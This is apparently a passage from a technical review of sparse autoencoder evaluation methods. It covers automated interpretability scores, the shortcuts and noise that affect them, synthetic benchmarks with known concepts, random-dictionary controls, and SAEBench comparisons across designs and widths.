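
The way researchers assemble the test can also reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, stores fuzzing tests in which most firing excerpts have the strongest token exactly in the middle. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On tests for 500 random GPT-2 Small latents, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that judged the same tests averaged 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. A rule that only counts the marks, and depends less on that reconstruction, reached 0.969.

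The judges may not have used the shortcut. Chen also cut excerpts at random positions, which removes the clue from the middle token, and had one commercial model simulate 49 latents. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the descriptions. Its average was higher on the original excerpts, at 0.478, but the latents ranked in a fairly similar order (rank correlation 0.73). The two sets of excerpts also differed in length and composition, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also reports the score that a rule ignoring the description can get on the same test.

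van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when researchers vary other parts of the procedure. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design of the SAE did, on every score they tested. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. With simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

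This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to pick individual latents. It matters less for an average over a dictionary, because random errors partly cancel out. But averages from different papers are hard to compare, because the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus. Even with all these choices fixed, the comparison can depend on the test. The largest difference between two SAE designs on Pythia-160M was moderate for simulation (0.44 standard deviations) and practically zero for fuzzing.

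### Rare latents

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a bad description of a latent that seldom fires can still get a perfect score. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens. A test of 1,000 random tokens has about a 90% chance of including none on which it fires. In that case, a judge given the incomplete description "Socrates" answers "does not fire" every time and gets a perfect score. The same would happen with almost any wrong description. A latent that fires nearly everywhere has the opposite problem, because the test contains no text on which it does not fire.

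Zhang and Wang direct this objection at yes-or-no scoring in general, but it doesn't apply to the test by Paulo and colleagues, who deliberately include 100 firing excerpts. If half of these are about Los Angeles, a judge given the description "Socrates" misses them, and the balanced accuracy is at most about 0.75. An uncommon second meaning is still easy to overlook, because the score can be as high as 0.975 if only five of the 100 excerpts are about Los Angeles.

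Deliberately choosing excerpts where a latent fires works only if there are enough of them. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents never fired in their 10 million tokens and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten firing examples per latent, they excluded 51% of their latents on Apertus-8B. A dictionary's average score may therefore leave out many of its rarest latents, and wide dictionaries are likely to have more of these.

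### Dominant latents and DAME

The most active latents raise a different difficulty. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of a latent on one input as its share of the total strength:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

If three latents fire with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is its average dominance over many inputs. Across the SAEs in the study, which had roughly 4,000 to 130,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents carried a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

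An unweighted average over latents barely changes when a few very active latents score badly. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents, and all of them score 0.65 except the ten most active, which score 0. The unweighted average is 0.6496. If we weight each latent by its share of total activation, and the ten account for 7.8%, the average is about 0.60. The weighted average is closer to what a researcher would find when reading the active latents on a real text.

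Zhang and Wang designed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) to test whether dominant latents are less interpretable. They sort latents by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups and sample 20 from each. The explainer receives a latent's 20 strongest sequences and writes a description of at most 15 words. Each test question contains three other sequences, one each from the latent's high, middle and low ranges of strength, and the judge must rank them using only the description. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, so random guessing would get one in six, or about 17%.

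Over more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but the dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 percentage points. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, and Zhang and Wang think this could be because those SAEs have a high L0. The overall gap remained when they compared latents that fire about equally often. It also appeared on artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as a judge.

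Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one TopK SAE, two latents with a similarity of 0.74 fired in different grammatical contexts, one on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, but adding either direction to the model's activation made the same next word more likely on most test prompts. The separate "mammal" latents for French and other text, described earlier, are a similar case.

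Lower L0 also tended to go with greater dominance, including in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width among SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Some of the gain in sparsity may therefore come from concentrating activation in a few broad latents, which is the opposite of what researchers want from sparsity.

DAME measures something narrower than interpretability. A latent could respond to exactly one concept while its strength varies for reasons that no short description covers. A judge who always identifies the lowest example and guesses between the other two would score 50%, even though the description is right about when the latent fires. But testing strength does help detect wrong descriptions. In a test with 80 artificial latents, DAME always scored a correct description higher than one that swapped the high and middle strengths, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22 of them.

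DAME doesn't solve the problem of rare latents either. It requires a latent to fire on at least 80 sequences, and Zhang and Wang typically search 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. The imagined Socrates latent would fire about three times in that sample, so DAME would leave it out. Dominance is only a share of activation strength, and a latent with a large share may still have little effect on the model's output.

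### Intrusion tests without descriptions

A latent can also be scored without a description, so that a bad description doesn't lower its score. Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI did this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by adapting the word intrusion test to latents. The judge sees five 32-token excerpts and has to pick out the intruder. The latent fires on four of them, all from the same tenth of its range of strengths, while only other latents fire on the intruder. The tokens on which the latent fires are highlighted, as are random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

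The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from four TopK SAEs, trained on different layers of the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found 65% of intruders overall and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same kind of test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. On a set of 40 latents, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. Llama 3.1 8B was much worse, finding only 27% of intruders.

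The older scores correlated less well with these human results on the same latents, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which uses a small embedding model to measure whether excerpts that activate a latent resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its correlation was only 0.48, probably because it compares whole excerpts and gives little weight to the highlighted tokens.

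In another version, all five excerpts made the latent fire, but the intruder came from a different range of activation strengths. If every latent stood for one concept that is either present or absent, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found up to 51% of these intruders, so for many latents, weak activations seem to mean something different from strong ones.

An intrusion test can still miss a latent's second meaning. Suppose the Socrates latent fires as often on Los Angeles as on Socrates. In half of all questions, the four firing excerpts split three to one, and a careful judge has to guess between the odd one and the real intruder. In the other half, they split evenly or all match, and the intruder is obvious. The latent would score about 75%, which is higher than the human average of 65% for real latents. The score measures whether the excerpts have enough in common to make an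 intruder stand out, and that can be true of a latent with more than one meaning.

### Agreement with people

Automated interpretability scores, if sound, cast doubt on ranking dictionaries by reconstruction. Across 246 SAEs from SAEBench, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and the benchmark's automated interpretability score. The SAEs differed in L0, which probably explains part of the correlation, because allowing more active latents improves reconstruction and may make each latent harder to describe. The result also deserves less weight if the automated score disagrees with human judgments.

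Paulo and colleagues asked people how well each latent's description fitted excerpts on which the latent fired. Two other papers added small human checks. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce absorption during training, had three people repeat the work of both the explainer and the judge. *From Input to Output* (2026), which presents an automated agent for interpreting latents, had two people rate the agent's conclusions.

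| Source | Human sample | Automated measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 descriptions | Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 descriptions | Simulation | 0.60 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 descriptions | Detection | 0.59 |
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 latents | Intrusion test | 0.85 |
| *C²R* | 30 latents | Prediction from a description | 0.74 |
| *From Input to Output* | 40 latents | Rating by a language model | 0.81 and 0.78 |

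These correlations are encouraging, and most are higher than those for NPMI on neural topic models, but they do not all measure the same thing. People who rate a description judge the explainer's work, while people who take an intrusion test judge the latent. Only the intrusion study gave people and the language model the same task without any description.

The samples are also small, about 200 latents and descriptions in total. The *C²R* check used BatchTopK SAEs and a modified version on Gemma-2-2B, and *From Input to Output* used Gemma Scope. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study that supports an automated score based on captions. The paper also reports that standard interpretability measures for SAEs did not correlate with that score or with one another.

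A language model can agree with people on individual latents and still rank dictionaries incorrectly. The latents in the intrusion study ranged from meaningless to obvious, which makes a high correlation more likely, as in the early tests of coherence scores. Two well-tuned SAEs may differ by only a few points, so a judge with a slight bias toward one design could reverse their order. Detecting that bias would require people to judge many latents from each design. The *C²R* check comes closest, covering two versions of an SAE at five levels of L0, but it used 30 latents, an average of three per combination.

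## Controlled experiments with known concepts and with random dictionaries

People and language models judge a latent by the texts on which it fires, so they can't check whether the network represents the concept they assign to it. To test whether a dictionary finds the concepts that the activations contain, researchers need a setting where they already know those concepts.

Two studies from 2024 used known concepts to evaluate SAEs trained on real networks. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. It scored SAEs against concepts that are definitely true or false of the board, such as "there is a knight on F3". A new training method improved both these scores and the older ones that need no labels, so the two kinds of score did not conflict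 there. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labels for a single task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

These settings cover few concepts, and a network may not represent a chess board the way a player would describe it. Artificial activations avoid the second problem, because the researcher chooses the directions and when each one is active.

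### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 concept directions, compared with 50 concepts in their earlier experiments on L0. Their program makes each activation in four steps:

1. It decides which concepts are active. The most common one is active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
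2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the concepts, which form 128 trees. A concept stays active only if its parent is active, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would.
3. It draws a strength for each active concept.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds the results to a fixed offset.

On average, 34 concepts are active at once. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the direction it overlaps most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would cause a similar overlap in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

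Two scores compare an SAE with the known concepts. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true directions, with each latent paired with a different direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The firing score is the average F1 score of the latents, each used as a detector for the concept it matches best. Suppose a concept is active on 100 inputs, and its latent fires on 90 of them and on 30 others. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and recall is 0.90, so F1 is about 0.82, even if the latent's direction is exactly right.

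The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of concepts, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents for everything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction and firing scores but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor direction and firing scores, so ranking the designs by reconstruction would have put one that recovered the concepts badly in first place. Reconstruction was an accurate way to compare JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which scored almost the same on every measure.

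The best SAE firing score was only about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that the activations contain enough information to detect these concepts almost perfectly, and that the SAEs failed to extract it.

The data probably favor Matryoshka SAEs somewhat. These SAEs are designed for hierarchies, two thirds of the concepts belong to one, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested no variant without a hierarchy. They also wrote a new training term for Matryoshka SAEs to reduce the number of latents that never fire. The overall pattern held when they changed the correlations and firing rates and made the hierarchy deeper. But when the strengths of the concepts varied widely, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best direction score.

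When concepts were more strongly correlated, explained variance rose for every SAE design except Matryoshka, while firing scores fell slightly. This fits the earlier proof that an SAE can reduce its error by mixing concepts that occur together.

### Why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks each latent to fit what the earlier picks left unexplained. If r is this remainder and d the chosen direction, with length 1, each pick changes the squared error as follows:

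‖r_new‖² = ‖r‖² − (d · r)²

The error therefore falls at every step unless the latent's direction d is exactly perpendicular to the remainder r, whether or not the concept d represents is present. The drop is larger when there are more latents in fewer dimensions. If 4,096 latents had random directions and the remainder were pure noise, the best-fitting latent would still remove more than 5% of the squared error in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536 dimensions. An ordinary encoder can't reduce the error this way as easily, because it computes all its scores at once from the original activation rather than from the remainder.

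Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of crowding by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, with L0 at 25. As the directions overlapped more, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit and fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's direction and firing scores fell, so its reconstruction improved while its account of the concepts got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple encoders are hard to beat in practice, even though better ones exist in theory.

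*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using several designs with about 24,000 latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but the least interpretable latents according to the automated score, and the score fell as more latents were active. They also had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, even though the design was built for hierarchies of concepts and had worked well on its inventors' small artificial dataset.

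The same experiment shows that a dictionary can have both good reconstruction and good latents. In a Tree SAE, a latent can fire only if its assigned parent fires. Tree SAEs explained more variance than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and scored about the same as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and interpretability. Cao and colleagues designed the Tree SAE themselves and report that many of its latents never fire, so others need to confirm its advantages.

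### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

If reconstruction can't be trusted to find the true concepts, its replacements need testing too. SAEBench includes two scores that test latents by switching them off.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The test then finds the N latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

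SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy before the change, A_abl the accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on fair data. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, so switching off the latents removed half of the damage.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no misleading data. The researcher trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as four professions, and switches off the N latents most important for one of them:

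TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If switching off the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the score for that class is 0.17. A dictionary scores higher on both tests when each concept has a few latents of its own. The standard N is 10, but SAEBench reports results for values from 2 to 500.

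### Which scores track the truth

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check SCR, TPP and sparse probing. Sparse probing finds the k latents that best predict a label and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only those. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 levels each, and made artificial versions of each test. The label in a probing task might be whether concept 1,347 is active, or whether either of two concepts is. The second kind of label imitates everyday concepts that a model may split into several.

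As a control, Chanin also made tasks about the 12,288 rarest concepts, which the SAEs have no room to represent. A good test of a dictionary should not depend much on these concepts. The table gives rank correlations between each test and the direction score, with k at 1, 4 and 16 for probing and N at 10, 100 and 500 for the other two tests.

| Test | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
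|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, combinations with a rare concept | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single rare concepts (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, since it tracked the ground truth at every setting and the rare concepts had little effect on it. Its main weakness is that it stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

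At its standard setting, TPP had no relation to the direction score. The correlation was higher at larger settings, but it was higher still for concepts the SAEs had no room for, so TPP seems to measure something else. Its correlation with the firing score was negative at every setting, from −0.69 to −0.49.

SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting, with a correlation of 0.65. But when Chanin tested a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 true directions with exactly the right strengths, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so zeroing ten also removes eight or nine others that the classifier may need. A dictionary that spreads the concept over ten latents would not have this problem. This effect would grow with N, which fits the correlation's reversal to −0.64 when N is 500.

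SCR also depends on details unrelated to the dictionary. Changing the batch size used to train its probe from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54 in a comparison that included the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones. On three variants of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and correlations from such small samples can vary widely by chance.

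The audit's results on real SAEs give further reasons to distrust TPP and SCR. But the artificial data can't show how accurate automated interpretability scores are, because calculating those scores requires text, and the artificial activations have no text associated with them.

### High explained variance with few true concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler test that gave SAEs a better chance. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 of them active at a time, independently. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect match was possible in principle.

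When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. Because the directions are so crowded, the sparse recovery theorem described earlier would guarantee a unique answer for at most five active directions, but TopK's success shows that the task was possible.

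In the more realistic version, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all the times a concept is active, so an SAE can get much of its reconstruction score from a small part of the dictionary it should learn. Reconstruction also could not have identified TopK as the best design here, since all four had the same score.

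Korznikov and colleagues then trained the same designs on the SynthSAEBench data. Recovery in this table is the average similarity between each true direction and the latent closest to it.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
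| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues present these numbers as further evidence that SAEs reconstruct well without finding the concepts. The absolute values support this, since an explained variance of 0.80 came with a recovery of only 0.32. But reconstruction would still have been an excellent guide for choosing among these SAEs, because it ranks the four designs in the same order as recovery at k = 20 and swaps only two nearly tied designs at k = 100.

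Matryoshka also ranks last in the table, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first on the same data. The two teams trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery measure appears to count every true concept, including rare ones that an SAE has missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's direction score averages over latents, so a dictionary that learns only the common concepts can still score high if it learns them well. Whether reconstruction ranks dictionaries correctly can therefore depend on which designs the researcher compares and what counts as recovery.

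### Limits of artificial data

The researchers built all these artificial activations as sums of sparse concepts, each with a fixed direction. Real activations may not have this form, since some concepts seem to lie on circles or other curved shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound. A design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to do better on a real network, but one that succeeds could still fail there.

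The results also depend on quantities that are unknown for language models, such as the number of concepts and how strongly they correlate. TopK's lead over the other designs may come from the values chosen for them. Korznikov and colleagues found no similar advantage on real activations and attribute TopK's success to the simplified setup. The experiments extend the earlier worked examples to a realistic scale, but neither can show how often SAEs for language models fail in this way.

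### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, where the true concepts are unknown, researchers can use negative controls. They build a dictionary that should not have learned much and see whether it scores worse than a normal one. Korznikov and colleagues tried three such controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
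- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random pattern, and only its threshold and its direction can change.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. In one of their tests, RAVEL, the experimenter replaces some latent strengths for the token "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score averages success on these two parts. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12.

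| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability (0.87 in the paper's abstract), and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

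Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, citing control scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But each control score comes from whichever control did best on that test. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The controls are uncomfortably close to trained SAEs but do not match them on most comparisons. In tests over two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three runs per dictionary.

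Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, even though each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction r. A latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is any direction perpendicular to r. Its similarity to v is then 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has almost no chance of exactly matching a given concept, which doesn't rule out a partial match. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to v, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

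When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Another control replaced all the weights with random ones and kept the same L0.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
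|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the dictionary without changing its probing or interpretability scores. Scores on the other three tests fell, although TPP varied so much between runs that its drop is uncertain. Reconstruction would also get worse, because adding up the wrong directions can't give back the original activation. A researcher who replaced reconstruction with automated interpretability would therefore no longer be able to detect this kind of fault. The random SAE did worse on every test, but without a computed baseline, its probing score of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but useful dictionary.

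The editing test also has a high baseline. On Llama-3-8B, one of the SAEs with a frozen decoder failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring at chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This may be because an edit that changes nothing still earns points for leaving other facts alone. Small differences in editing score between a control and a trained SAE are therefore weak evidence on that model.

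Explained variance was the only score that separated trained SAEs from the controls in all 30 comparisons. It is more sensitive to training than the scores meant to replace it, but this doesn't mean training finds the true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training and 0.86 near the end, when most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

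### Untrained networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual but removes what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of a similar size. They also gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

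A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and those for the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks. The difference was clearer in smaller models, where random networks had lower interpretability scores, so the paper's title is broader than its results.

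The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on much of the structure of its input. Each word has its own vector, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in random networks. The two kinds of network had different latents, but the difference didn't show up in the interpretability score.

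An SAE that scores well on a random network hasn't necessarily failed, since the network does process its input and the SAE may describe that processing correctly. But a high interpretability score doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

The difference between trained and random networks also depends on the data. In the chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words are already sparse and meaningful before a network processes them, whereas a useful chess concept may not appear as directly in the list of moves.

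For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained network scored much higher than those for the random one on most tests, especially sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. The two studies agree about the interpretability score, and SAEBench also shows that tests with labels can detect what a network has learned. Some of the gap in probing comes from the networks themselves, because a probe using the whole activation reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. TPP scores were not higher for the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, and that TPP is especially hard to compare when the probes start from different accuracies.

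## Benchmarks across many dictionaries: disagreement and noise

To learn how often different scores disagree about SAEs for real language models, researchers have to train many SAEs and run many tests on each. Experiments with known concepts can't show this. Karvonen and colleagues did this work for SAEBench, training over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences between designs can't come from the training data.

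SAEBench has eight scores. Six have come up already: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and the editing test RAVEL. The other two measure absorption and unlearning.

The absorption score again uses first letters, with a linear probe for each letter. On a given token, the researcher adds up how much of the probe's direction the main latents for that letter contribute, and does the same for all other latents that contribute to it. If the main latents account for less of the direction than the activation contains, the score is

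absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of main latents + contribution of other latents)

If the main "starts with S" latents contribute 3 and the others contribute 1, the score is 0.25. Unlike the original measure, this one counts cases where the main latents fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed part.

The unlearning score tests whether an SAE can remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The researcher picks latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The score measures how far accuracy on dangerous biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%. This score is the least developed of the eight, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets, leaving little to unlearn on the others.

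### Reconstruction against the other scores

Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, designs differed clearly in loss recovered when L0 was below 100. From best to worst, they ranked BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. (P-annealing, the training method from the chess and Othello study, starts with the L1 penalty and gradually moves toward penalizing the number of active latents.) Although Matryoshka ranked fifth on loss recovered, it had the best results on five of the eight scores for L0 between about 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Its lead on absorption and SCR was roughly 30% to 40%.

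Some of this lead is expected because the Matryoshka design is meant to prevent absorption. The comparison between Gated and p-annealed SAEs is more informative because neither design targets absorption. P-annealed SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, even though Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered.

The weakest design also had the worst reconstruction score. ReLU SAEs had the lowest loss recovered, and every other design beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. As with perplexity, a large gap in the predictive score was informative, but among the stronger designs a better score did not reliably mean better latents.

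The rankings also depended on sparsity and on the language model. Most designs scored similarly on loss recovered at L0 values between 100 and 500, and Matryoshka often lost its lead on the other scores above 200. ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest of all when the probe could use only one latent. Reconstruction followed the same trends on Pythia-160M as on Gemma, but Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That may be right, but SCR also gave erratic results on artificial data, so the test itself could be unreliable.

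If we set aside SCR and TPP for this reason, Matryoshka still leads on absorption, probing and RAVEL. This is decent evidence that its latents are better than its reconstruction score suggests, at least on Gemma-2-2B. However, the absorption test covers only spelling, and different designs had similar probing scores.

### Wider dictionaries

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability across designs. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. The pattern was similar for the public Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 16,000 to 1 million latents. Those with more latents did better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

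Karvonen and colleagues think wide dictionaries split concepts too finely, so that no small group of latents contains a whole concept. A simpler possible explanation for the SCR results is that switching off 20 latents affects a smaller share of a wide dictionary. They checked this by switching off between 5 and 500 latents. SCR still fell with width for most designs, although ReLU SAEs improved from a very low level. Training may also play a part, because all the SAEs saw the same number of tokens, so a latent in a wide dictionary may have had fewer examples to learn from.

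Given this result, replacing reconstruction with automated interpretability is risky. The widest dictionary scores best on both, so using them together would not reveal that absorption had become worse. Automated interpretability tests latents one at a time, and a narrow latent can be very easy to describe even if it activates where a general latent should.

### No combined score

The best L0 also depends on the score. A low L0 often improves automated interpretability scores, while a high one improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduces absorption. Probing and SCR scores are sometimes highest at an intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

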